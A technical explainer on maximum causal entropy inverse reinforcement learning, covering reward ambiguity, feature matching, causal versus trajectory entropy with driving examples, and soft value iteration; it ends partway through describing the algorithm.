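# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and how it differs from a simplicity prior

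## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, such as a taxi driver or a robot, from a record of what it does. The answer is a reward function, which gives a number to each situation and action, chosen so that an agent pursuing a high total would behave roughly as the record shows. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by an engineer, and an algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a high total.

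The inverse problem matters because people find rewards hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and a mild preference for the middle lane. Both could drive, but neither was confident that he could state the exact trade-off. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

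Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is one way of inferring a reward from behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time. Among all the ways of behaving that match chosen statistics of the demonstrations, the method picks the most random one and infers a reward from it. This differs from applying Occam's razor to what people want, although choosing the most random behaviour and choosing the simplest explanation can both sound like assuming as little as possible.

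### A driver as a decision process

Suppose a driver goes from home to work every morning and an observer logs the route. This is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (here, the road segments the car can be on) and a set of actions (the turns available at the end of each segment). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. They depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A right turn leads to one place with certainty on a plain road map, but the outcome is random if the model includes road closures and breakdowns. The process also needs a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and either a fixed end or a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

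In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built such a model of the roads around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. The demonstrations came from 25 taxi drivers, whose GPS traces covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. Each trip's destination was a state in which the driver incurred no further penalties.

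A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, one sequence of states and actions from start to end, and the probability of a trajectory is the product of the starting probability, the policy's probability for every action and the environment's probability for every transition. The quantity an agent pursues is the expected return:

G(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

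A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In inverse reinforcement learning, the setup is the same except that the reward function r is not given. Instead, we have demonstrations produced by a person or agent, called the demonstrator.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of degeneracy, which is that an observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. For example, if a reward function gives zero to everything, every route earns the same total, so whichever route a driver took is optimal. This reward function fits every driver, so it can't distinguish one driver from another. Jordan Alexander makes this point in *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), an introduction to Ng and Russell's work.

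Ruling out the zero reward does not help much. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, give the example of an agent that moves from location A to location B. The agent may like B or dislike A. Both rewards fit the movement equally well, and more observations of the same movement cannot distinguish between them.

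The difference shows once the world changes. Suppose A is a suburb, B is the city centre, and a new road opens to the coast. A driver who wanted to get away from the suburb may well take it, but a driver who wanted to reach the centre has no reason to. Some ambiguities are harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. Others do change it, as Gleave and Toyer point out, perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited, which is where someone would most want to use the inferred reward.

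Ng and Russell used two heuristics to choose among the rewards that explained the observed policy equally well. They looked for the reward under which that policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin, and they penalised the size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. According to The Gradient, the second heuristic works like regularisation in supervised learning, in that a larger penalty gives a simpler estimated reward. An explicit preference for simple rewards therefore dates from the start of the field, when it was a separate term in the objective whose strength the user set by hand.

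### Matching features

Learning a separate reward for each of 300,000 road segments would take far more data than a driver supplies. Researchers therefore usually describe states and actions by features, which are measured quantities on which the reward may depend. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, including miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. If φ(s, a) is the list of feature values and we assume the reward is linear in them, then r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where w is the list of reward weights. The expected feature totals of a policy π are μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]. For the commuter, these might be the average minutes and the average number of turns per trip.

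Abbeel and Ng saw that an imitator can do as well as the demonstrator without settling which reward is the right one. It is enough to match the feature totals. The argument takes two lines:

G(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

if μ(π) = μ(demonstrator), then w · μ(π) = w · μ(demonstrator) for every w

The second line does not depend on w, so the guarantee holds for every linear reward, including the demonstrator's. If the two lists of totals are only approximately equal, within a distance ε of each other, and w has length at most one, the two returns differ by at most ε.

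The guarantee covers the learned policy's performance but not the weights, as Abbeel and Ng noted. They tested their algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The learned policy copied it closely, spending all its time in the middle lane and 5.4 percent of its time in collision, compared with 6.0 percent for the demonstrator. Most of the weights in the experiment made intuitive sense, but this policy's weights were about −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, even though nothing in the style favoured one side over the other.

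A small example shows a more serious limit. Suppose the commuter has three routes: a motorway that takes 20 minutes, a main road that takes 30 and back streets that take 40. The commuter takes the main road every day. The observer records one feature, minutes of driving, and finds an average of 30. At least three policies match that average.

| Policy | Motorway (20 min) | Main road (30 min) | Back streets (40 min) | Average minutes | Entropy |
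|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 bits |
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 30 | 1 bit |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 30 | 1.58 bits |

Under any reward that depends only on minutes, all three policies earn the same on average, as guaranteed. But suppose the commuter is afraid of motorways, and the true reward is −1 for each minute and a further −15 for using the motorway. The main road then earns −30, the motorway −35 and the back streets −40, so the commuter's habit is optimal. An imitator that follows the equal-thirds policy averages −35, and one that flips the coin averages −37.5. Both match the commuter's average minutes but do worse because the observer left motorway use out of the features to be matched.

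If the true reward is a linear function of the features plus some remainder, Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is at most proportional to the largest value the remainder takes. The observer can reduce this loss by recording more features. If motorway use is a feature, matching the commuter's total of zero rules out the motorway, and an average of 30 minutes then leaves only the main road. In the extreme case of one feature for every pair of state and action, any reward function is linear in the features. Matching then fixes the policy wherever the demonstrator went, but the observer needs enough demonstrations to estimate every total.

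With any shorter list of features, many policies will usually satisfy the constraint. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns a set of policies. Either a person picks one by inspection, or the algorithm mixes them by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues objected that many different mixtures match the same totals and that the procedure provides no way to choose among them.

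### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with an idea from statistical physics. Shannon entropy, named after the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves someone about the outcome:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base two. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For n possible outcomes, that maximum is log n. The last column of the table gives the entropy of each policy's distribution over routes.

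In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that when we know only certain averages, we should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with them. He reasoned that any other choice assumes information we don't have. For the commuter, this means giving each of the three routes a probability of one third. The fixed habit and the coin flip also agree with the average of 30 minutes, but each rules out at least one route, which the average gives no reason to do.

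Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification, which does not rest on intuitions about ignorance. In this justification, a forecaster assigns probabilities to the routes and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the route the driver takes. An opponent chooses how the driver actually behaves, constrained only by the known averages. A forecaster who gives the main road a probability of 1 receives an infinite penalty the first time the driver takes the motorway. One who gives each of the three routes a probability of one third receives a penalty of 1.58 bits whichever route the driver takes. The maximum entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected penalty. This makes it a safe prediction, but does not imply that drivers choose at random.

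The principle also produces a reward. Suppose the observed average were 27 minutes. The highest-entropy distribution with that average gives the motorway a probability of about 0.49, the main road 0.31 and the back streets 0.19. Each extra ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by about 0.63, so the probabilities have the form exp(w × minutes), scaled to sum to one, with w near −0.047. This w is the inferred reward weight. As Ziebart and colleagues put it, routes with equal rewards are equally probable in this model, and routes with higher rewards are exponentially more probable.

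At an average of 30 minutes, w is exactly zero. The commuter took the main road every day, disliked every minute of driving and feared motorways, yet the inferred reward function is zero everywhere. This is the correct result of the calculation, because the only information the observer supplied was the average time.

In this example, the driver makes one choice and chance plays no part. When chance does play a part, the method uses causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the driver knew when choosing it.

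### Description length and simplicity priors

In the technical sense, something is simple if it has a short description length, which is the length of the shortest program or code that specifies it. When the code may be any computer program, this length is called Kolmogorov complexity. "Minus one for each minute" is a short description of a reward function for the whole of Pittsburgh. A table with an unrelated number for each of 300,000 road segments is a long one, needing 2.4 million bits at eight bits per number.

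A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities before any demonstrations arrive. If L(r) is the description length of reward function r in bits, the prior gives r a weight proportional to

2^(−L(r))

Each extra bit of description halves a reward's prior weight, so a reward that takes ten fewer bits to describe starts out 1,024 times as probable. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward. If two rewards predict the behaviour equally well, their relative probability depends only on the prior. This is true of the driver who likes B and the driver who dislikes A.

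The length of a reward's description depends on the language it is written in. If the language has a built-in word for minutes, a reward based on driving time is short and one based on fuel needs a formula, but the order may flip if the built-in word is for fuel instead. A language could even have a single symbol for the full table of 300,000 numbers. A theorem shows that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the description lengths of any object differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the rewards in this section take only a few dozen bits, so a translator of a thousand bits could overturn every comparison. A simplicity prior over rewards therefore means little until its language is specified.

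Entropy and description length are both measured in bits, but a policy with a short description can have low or high entropy. "Always take the main road" and "choose a route at random" are both short descriptions, but the first policy has zero entropy and the second has the maximum.

### Where a preference can sit

Any method that returns one reward from a log of trips must choose between candidates that fit the log equally well. It can make this choice among behaviours. For example, when a fixed habit and a policy of taking each of three routes a third of the time both match the recorded minutes, it can choose the equal-thirds policy. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy makes this kind of choice and applies to the probabilities of routes.

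It can also break ties among rewards, as a simplicity prior does and as Ng and Russell's penalty did. Shehab and colleagues also break ties, by selecting a reward that changes as few times as possible from all those that fit a policy, and they cite Occam's razor as a reason.

The observer also has to supply a model of how the demonstrator makes decisions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of the expert's planning algorithm. One observer may assume that the driver always takes the best route, and another that the driver is only more likely to take better routes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice commonly assume that the driver chooses optimally using information the observer cannot see, so the choices only appear random.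 The observer can infer a different reward from the same log under each assumption.

These preferences are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same result. A policy of equal thirds is the most random one that fits the commuter's 30 minutes. The reward that goes with it, zero everywhere, is about as short to describe as a reward can be. A driver who chose noisily and did not care about time would also follow this policy. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning returns the policy and the reward together, and the result alone does not show whether the method contains a preference over behaviour, over rewards, or over models of the demonstrator.

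## Choosing which entropy to maximise

A commuter who picks one of three routes makes a single choice, so there is only one entropy to calculate. A driver crossing a city makes a choice at every junction, and some of the results depend on chance, such as whether a bridge is open. The uncertainty about the trip comes partly from the driver and partly from the bridge, and anyone using the method has to decide whether the entropy should include both. Ziebart and his co-authors answered this differently in 2008 and 2010.

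### Entropy over whole trajectories

In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues treated each complete trajectory as one possible outcome. They then applied Jaynes's principle, with the demonstrator's feature totals as the known averages. If every action has a certain result, the highest-entropy distribution is

P(τ) = exp( w · φ(τ) ) / Z(w)

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory τ, so w · φ(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. As in the commuter example, the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, here by dividing by Z(w), the sum of exp(w · φ(τ)) over every possible trajectory.

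The researchers chose the weights w that make the demonstrated trajectories most probable. In a deterministic environment, this search has no suboptimal local maxima. At the solution, the model's feature totals equal the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies.

Other probabilistic methods of the time assigned probabilities to actions one junction at a time. They made an action's probability grow exponentially with the reward of the best route that begins with it. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small map with three equally good routes from A to B. One road leads directly to B, and the other leads to a second junction, where it splits in two. The action-by-action model gives the direct road a probability of 50 percent and the other two routes 25 percent each, while the trajectory model gives each route one third. They objected that the action-by-action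 model gives higher probabilities to routes with fewer branches, so the best route may not be the most probable one. But a driver who tosses a coin at every junction would produce 50, 25 and 25 percent, so the better model depends on how the driver chooses.

### The taxi experiment

The researchers tested the method on their Pittsburgh taxi traces, which recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving. They cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The features covered road type, turns, speed and number of lanes. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

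One baseline chose the route with the shortest expected travel time. Another, maximum margin planning, searches for weights under which the demonstrated routes score better than the alternatives by a wide margin. From the action-by-action model, the researchers took either the most probable route or the route that scored best under its learned weights.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% overlap | Average log probability |
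|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action by action, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy over trajectories | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The trajectory model's lead was statistically significant on every measure. On shared distance, it beat the travel-time baseline by more than six percentage points, but the best action-by-action result by only one. Most of the improvement in predicted routes therefore came from learning drivers' preferences rather than from the choice of probability model.

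The gap in log probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the trajectory model made a typical real route almost three times as probable as the action-by-action model did. This figure is uncertain, partly because the paper's text describes the measure as an average over training trips, while the table caption refers to withheld trips. For speed, the researchers also fitted the trajectory model within a restricted class of reasonably good routes. If they scored it within that class too, part of its lead comes from having fewer routes to spread its probability over.

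A follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, reported results for a version that also used the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. This version's predictions shared 82.6 percent of their distance with the real routes, compared with 72.5 percent for predictions based on travel time and about 62 percent for models that predicted each turn from the frequency of past turns.

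The researchers modelled Pittsburgh's roads as deterministic, so a given turn at a given junction always leads to the same road segment. These results therefore provide no evidence about environments where the outcome of an action depends on chance.

### Separating the driver's choices from chance

In a random environment, the entropy of a trajectory has two sources. The chain rule of probability separates them. For a Markov decision process with a known starting state,

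H(trajectory) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | Sₜ) + Σₜ H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t. The first sum is action entropy, the uncertainty about what the driver does in each state. The second sum is transition entropy, the uncertainty about what happens next once the driver has acted. As Gleave and Toyer point out, a method that maximises the total favours actions with uncertain results. A driver can raise the total by heading for a bridge that may be closed, even though this says nothing about whether the driver likes bridges.

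Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed keeping only the action entropy. They took the tools from information theory, where researchers had used them to study communication channels with feedback. The first is causally conditioned probability, written with a double bar:

P(A ‖ S) = Πₜ P(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

This is the probability of a sequence of actions when each action may depend only on the states and actions up to that moment. Causal entropy is the corresponding uncertainty:

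H(A ‖ S) = E[ −log P(A ‖ S) ] = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

When the policy in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state, each term reduces to H(Aₜ | Sₜ), and causal entropy equals the action entropy in the chain rule. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still explains "causal" as excluding information from later in the trajectory.

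Ordinary conditional probability, written with a single bar, looks very similar:

P(A | S) = Πₜ P(Aₜ | S₁, …, S_T, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Conditional entropy differs from causal entropy only in conditioning each action on all the states up to the end of the trip, at time T, including those that come after the action. Suppose a driver chooses between an ordinary road and a shortcut. If we know the driver was later in a traffic jam on the shortcut, we know which road the driver chose. The entropy of the action given all the states is therefore zero whatever the driver's policy, so maximising it cannot distinguish one policy from another. The causal entropy is one bit if the driver is equally likely to take either road. In general, causal entropy is at least as large as conditional entropy, because also conditioning on later states cannot increase entropy.

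### One risky action under three calculations

Suppose the ordinary road gives a reward of 0. The shortcut gives +2 if it is clear and −2 if it is jammed, each with probability 1/2, and the driver can't tell which in advance. Both choices have an expected reward of 0.

For a given reward, the feature-matching problem becomes maximising expected reward plus entropy. Let p be the probability of taking the shortcut and h(p) the entropy of that choice, using natural logarithms.

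The causal entropy is 0 + h(p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Maximising it therefore makes a driver with no reason to prefer either road equally likely to take each.

Trajectory entropy also counts the uncertainty about the traffic, which is log 2 whenever the driver takes the shortcut. The quantity to maximise becomes h(p) + p log 2, which is largest at p = 2/3. This gives each of the three possible trajectories (ordinary road, clear shortcut, jammed shortcut) a probability of one third. The calculation doesn't change the dynamics, so the shortcut is still clear half the time. The mistake is that the model assigns the shortcut a higher probability only because its traffic is unpredictable.

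The 2008 paper's formula for random environments makes a different mistake. Ziebart and colleagues began by imagining that chance settles the result of every possible action in advance. The world is then deterministic, and the original formula applies. Averaging over all the ways chance could settle things is usually too expensive. They therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the constant Z is the same in every case. This left the original formula with the transition probabilities multiplied in:

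P(τ) ≈ exp( w · φ(τ) ) / Z × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Applied to the driver, it gives the following.

| Trajectory | Transition probability × exp(reward) | Probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 1 × e⁰ = 1 | 0.21 |
| Shortcut, clear | 1/2 × e² = 3.69 | 0.78 |
| Shortcut, jammed | 1/2 × e⁻² = 0.07 | 0.01 |

The shortcut's total probability is about 0.79, and 98 percent of that belongs to the trajectory in which the road is clear. No policy could produce this distribution, because a driver who takes the shortcut finds it clear only half the time. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) explains more generally that in a random environment, the distribution over paths with the highest entropy may not separate into a policy and the true dynamics. The assumption about Z also fails here, because Z is 1 + e², or about 8.4, if chance has already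 made the shortcut clear, and about 1.1 if chance has jammed it.

### Why the 2008 formula takes risks

Moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential shows where the optimism comes from. A trajectory's score becomes its total reward plus the log probabilities of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer describe this as letting the agent obtain the outcome it wants at a "log cost". A clear road, which has probability 1/2, lowers the score by log 2, about 0.69, but adds a reward of 2.

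*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains the same problem in terms of control. The formula describes an agent that can partly choose what the environment does, but is penalised for departing from the true dynamics. In the example, raising the chance of a clear road from 50 to 98 percent lifts the shortcut's expected payoff from 0 to 1.93. Subtracting the penalty of 0.60 leaves 1.33, so the probability of taking the shortcut is exp(1.33) / (exp(1.33) + exp(0)), or 0.79. Soft value iteration, the dynamic programming method used with causal entropy, instead values an action at the plain average over its possible results, which here is 0.

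Changing the payoffs separates this error from the one that trajectory entropy makes.

| Payoffs of the shortcut (equal chances) | Causal entropy | Trajectory entropy, true dynamics | 2008 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| +2 or −2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| +2 or −100 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.79 |

Trajectory entropy adds a fixed bonus for unpredictability, even when nothing is at stake, and a large enough expected loss outweighs it. The 2008 formula adds no bonus when the outcomes are equally good, but it gives almost no weight to disasters, since exp(−100) is practically zero. Gleave and Toyer make the same point with a case simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path of two steps, or try to reach it in one step with an even chance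 of landing in a state worth −100 instead. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the formula favours the gamble, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

Some people like risk, and the formula might predict their actions correctly. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) notes that a risk-seeking utility function leads to the same objective. However, the shortcut is still jammed half the time even if the driver enjoys gambling, so the 98 percent remains wrong.

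These errors carry over to the inferred reward. Suppose a driver takes the shortcut on half of all days, and an observer who knows the payoffs fits one extra weight for how much the driver likes or dislikes the shortcut itself. That weight is 0 with causal entropy, −0.69 with trajectory entropy, and −1.33 with the 2008 formula. With trajectory entropy, the weight has to cancel the model's bonus for unpredictable traffic. Both negative weights make an indifferent driver appear to dislike the shortcut. They come from a wrong model of what the driver knows and controls, and have nothing to do with how simple the reward is.

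### A second derivation of the same formula

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were more sympathetic to the 2008 model. They agreed that its original derivation for random environments was heuristic, and they supplied an exact one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution p departs from another distribution q:

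D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(τ) log( p(τ) / q(τ) )

Let q(τ) be the product of the environment's own probabilities along the trajectory, with no policy included. Snoswell and colleagues proved that the 2008 formula minimises the divergence from q(τ) among distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature totals. They interpret it as the model that agrees best with the environment's dynamics while matching those features.

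The proof lets p be any distribution over trajectories, including ones that change the odds of a traffic jam. Suppose instead that p must consist of a policy combined with the true dynamics. The environment's probabilities then appear in both p and q and cancel, which leaves

D(p ‖ q) = E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = −H(A ‖ S)

When the dynamics are held fixed, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising causal entropy. The 2008 formula and the causal method therefore share an objective, but only the 2008 formula lets the model alter the environment. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* also recommends holding the dynamics fixed. The exact derivation shows that the 2008 formula solves a well-defined problem, but that doesn't make it a good description of a driver, who has no influence over the traffic.

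Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximate the expected feature totals, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards better in their experiments.

The older method is still well regarded despite these criticisms. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it partly on the grounds that it handles randomness in the environment. The method does produce probabilities for a random environment, but they can be as unrealistic as the 98 percent above.

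### The pursuit-evasion experiment

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) tested whether the choice of entropy affects predictions. They simulated three agents moving on a four-by-four grid. Each agent had a mobility, the probability that an attempted move would succeed, between 0.2 and 1. Each also had a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others, so an agent could chase one agent while fleeing the other. There were no captures, so agents carried on after meeting.

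The researchers drew the mobilities and utilities at random and computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons. To generate behaviour, they repeatedly picked a horizon at random and took an action from the optimal policy for that horizon. This produced some intricate strategies, such as an evader helping its pursuer corner a more desirable target so that the pursuer would spare the evader.

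For each of six parameter settings, the models learned from five trajectories of 40 time steps and then predicted the actions in a sixth trajectory. They received the mobilities, locations and past actions, and had to infer the utilities.

The researchers compared the causal entropy model with a latent conditional random field, which averages over future states. This second model weights each possible future by its probability and the exponential of its reward, then adds up the weights for each action. The 2008 paper handled randomness in the same way. The researchers scored both models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions the agents take.

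The causal entropy model consistently did better across the three agents and six settings. Ziebart and colleagues attributed this to the same log penalty that distorts the driver's choice. An agent with a mobility of 0.2 fails in four out of five attempts to move. The rival model lets it assume success for a penalty of log 5, or about 1.6, which the utility from several steps near agents it wants to be near can easily outweigh.

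The experiment supports causal entropy in an environment where chance matters a lot, but it is small. Each setting had a single test trajectory, and the paper presents the result as a scatter plot without stating the average improvement. The agents were simulated, but their randomness came from changing horizons, so the data did not follow the causal entropy model's own assumptions. This makes the model's success more informative. The paper's other two experiments, on hovering a helicopter and diagnosing a faulty car, used different kinds of baseline, so they do not compare the entropies. The theoretical case is stronger, because the paper proves a worst-case guarantee for causal entropy's predictions that the alternatives lack.

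### When the choice makes no difference

If every action has only one possible result, the transition entropy is zero, so trajectory entropy equals causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer prove that if the starting state is also known, the causal method gives the same probabilities as the original 2008 formula. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also treats the two models as identical in this case. The taxi results are therefore evidence for the causal method too.

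The two methods agree on the map with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, the causal method gives probability 2/3 to the road that later splits, because that road leaves the driver another choice. At the second junction, it gives each branch 1/2. Each route therefore has probability 1/3, as in the trajectory model. The first choice has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The second has an entropy of 1 bit and arises two thirds of the time, so the expected total is 1.58 bits, the entropy of three equally likely routes.

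Trajectory entropy with the true dynamics also selects the same policy as causal entropy if the outcome of every action is equally unpredictable in every state and all trips have the same number of steps. The transition entropy is then the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is selected. The 2008 formula can still be wrong, because its error depends on how much the payoffs vary.

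The distinction matters in practice because several later methods rely on deterministic dynamics. Guided cost learning, which extends the approach to robot control without a known model of the environment, starts from the trajectory formula. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell demonstrated actions from imitated ones, can start from causal entropy, but Gleave and Toyer note that many of its key results hold only in deterministic environments. In a highly random environment, users of either method need separate evidence that the inferred reward does not partly reflect luck.

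## Computing the policy and the reward weights

The user has to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature totals. The reward weights arise during this calculation as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match, so the user doesn't need a reward function to begin.

### The constrained problem

Consider a process with T steps and no discounting, and let μ̂ be the feature totals averaged over the demonstrations. The problem is to

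maximise H(A ‖ S) over policies π

subject to μ(π) = μ̂, and Σₐ πₜ(a | s) = 1 for every state s and step t

The user supplies the states, actions, transition probabilities, features and demonstrations. The policy may change with the step t, because a driver with two turns remaining may choose differently from one with twenty.

The standard way to handle such constraints is to attach a multiplier to each one and add the result to the quantity being maximised. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a list w, this gives the Lagrangian:

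Λ(π, w) = H(A ‖ S) + w · ( μ(π) − μ̂ )

For a policy that matches the totals, the bracket is zero and Λ is simply the policy's entropy. If the multiplier for minutes is negative, a policy that drives for longer than the demonstrator has a lower Λ. Entropy and feature totals are both expectations over trajectories, so we can combine them:

Λ(π, w) = E[ Σₜ ( w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] − w · μ̂

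For a given w, the last term is the same for every policy. The other terms are the expected total of w · φ(s, a) and a bonus for randomness, so w · φ(s, a) plays the role of a reward function, and this is where the inferred reward comes from. Gleave and Toyer consider it only "(somewhat) justified" to interpret the multipliers as reward weights. Solving the problem never involves comparing one reward function with another, and the multipliers take whatever values the matching requires.

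### From multipliers to a policy

For a given w, we can find the policy that maximises Λ by working backwards from the last step. In state s at step T, the action probabilities must sum to one and maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) ( w · φ(s, a) − log π(a | s) )

The sum-to-one condition gets its own multiplier, λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a | s) to zero gives

w · φ(s, a) − log π(a | s) − 1 + λ = 0

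so π(a | s) equals exp( w · φ(s, a) ) times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to one, which means

π(a | s) = exp( w · φ(s, a) ) / Σ_b exp( w · φ(s, b) )

With these probabilities, the sum reaches its maximum, log Σₐ exp( w · φ(s, a) ), which is the soft value of the state, V(s).

One step earlier, an action also affects which state comes next. Its score is therefore w · φ(s, a) plus the average soft value of the possible next states, and the same algebra applies to these scores. For every step,

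Qₜ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a ]

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp( Qₜ(s, a) )

πₜ(a | s) = exp( Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) )

where s′ is the next state and V is zero after the last step. These are the soft Bellman equations. Richard Bellman's original equation has a plain maximum over actions in the second line. Soft value iteration solves the soft equations from the last step to the first. In an infinite process with a discount factor γ, the user multiplies the expected next value by γ and repeats the equations until the values settle.

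With n actions, the log of the sum of exponentials is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most log n. The excess reflects the randomness still available to the driver. On the map with three equally good routes, the junction where the road splits in two has a soft value of log 2. At the junction before it, the road to the split has a Q of log 2 and the direct road has a Q of 0. Their exponentials are 2 and 1, so the driver takes the road to the split with probability 2/3.

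### Whether the problem is convex

In a convex problem, any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed, and any local optimum is global. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) describe the maximum causal entropy problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it is "not convex in general". Both are right because they use different variables.

Suppose a driver reaches a bridge only by turning left at two junctions in a row. The probability of turning left is p at the first junction and q at the second, and the demonstrator used the bridge on one trip in four. Matching the demonstrator's bridge use requires pq = 1/4. Both p = 1, q = 1/4 and p = 1/4, q = 1 satisfy this. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives p = q = 5/8, which uses the bridge on 39 percent of trips. The set of matching policies is therefore not convex in the action probabilities, the variables Gleave and Toyer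 use.

We can instead average the probabilities of whole sequences of turns. "Left, then left" has probability 1/4 under both policies, so it also has probability 1/4 under the average, which corresponds to a proper policy with p = 5/8 and q = 2/5. The proof by Ziebart and colleagues treats the causally conditioned probability of the whole action sequence, P(A ‖ S), as the variable. Expected feature totals are linear in this probability, so the feature constraints are linear too.

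A third choice is the frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* credits Zhou and co-workers with using these frequencies in 2018 to make the infinite-horizon problem convex. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the general phenomenon "hidden convexity".

For each w, let g(w) be the largest value of Λ over all policies. This dual function is convex in w because it is the maximum of functions that are each linear in w, so the search for weights has no false optima. Because of hidden convexity, when a matching policy exists, the lowest value of g equals the highest entropy in the original problem. The user can therefore minimise g without dealing with the awkward shape of the set of policies.

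### The algorithm

Each round of the algorithm starts from the current weights, which may be zero or random.

1. The backward pass runs soft value iteration from the last step to the first and produces the policy for the current weights.
2. The forward pass starts from the distribution of starting states and follows that policy through the transition probabilities. It computes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, and so its expected feature totals μ(π).
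3. The update moves the weights by a step of size α in the direction of the observed totals minus the expected totals:

w ← w + α ( μ̂ − μ(π) )

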